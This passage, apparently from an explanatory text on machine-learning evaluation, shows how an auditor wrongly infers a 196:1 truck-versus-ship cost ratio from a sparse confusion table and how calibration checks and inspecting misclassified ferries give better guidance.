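The permitted ratio of u(truck) to u(ship) ranges from 20/995 (about 1:50) to 980/5 (196:1). The sparsest table is at the more extreme end, so the software reports that trucks matter 196 times as much as ships. The auditor writes that the network has learned to disregard ships and recommends retraining it with a weight of 196 on ships.

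If the vendor had trained it from another random start, the same network might have mislabelled 20 trucks and 5 ships. The software would then have reported 196 to 1 in favour of ships. The recommended weight could also do harm. An ideal network trained with it would output "ship" whenever the probability of a ship exceeded about 0.5%, so it would mislabel many more trucks.

The auditor could have learned more from the confidence scores. If about 30% of the pictures with a ship score of 0.3 show ships, and the other scores match the observed rates just as well, the odds rule gives a weight ratio of 1. The auditor could also have looked at the 20 mislabelled ships. Suppose all of them are car ferries photographed with their ramps down and trucks on board, and the test set contains only 30 ferries. The network then recognises a third of the ferries and all the other ships. The port needs more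 pictures of ferries in the training set, which the auditor could not have learned from a ranking of trucks against ships.
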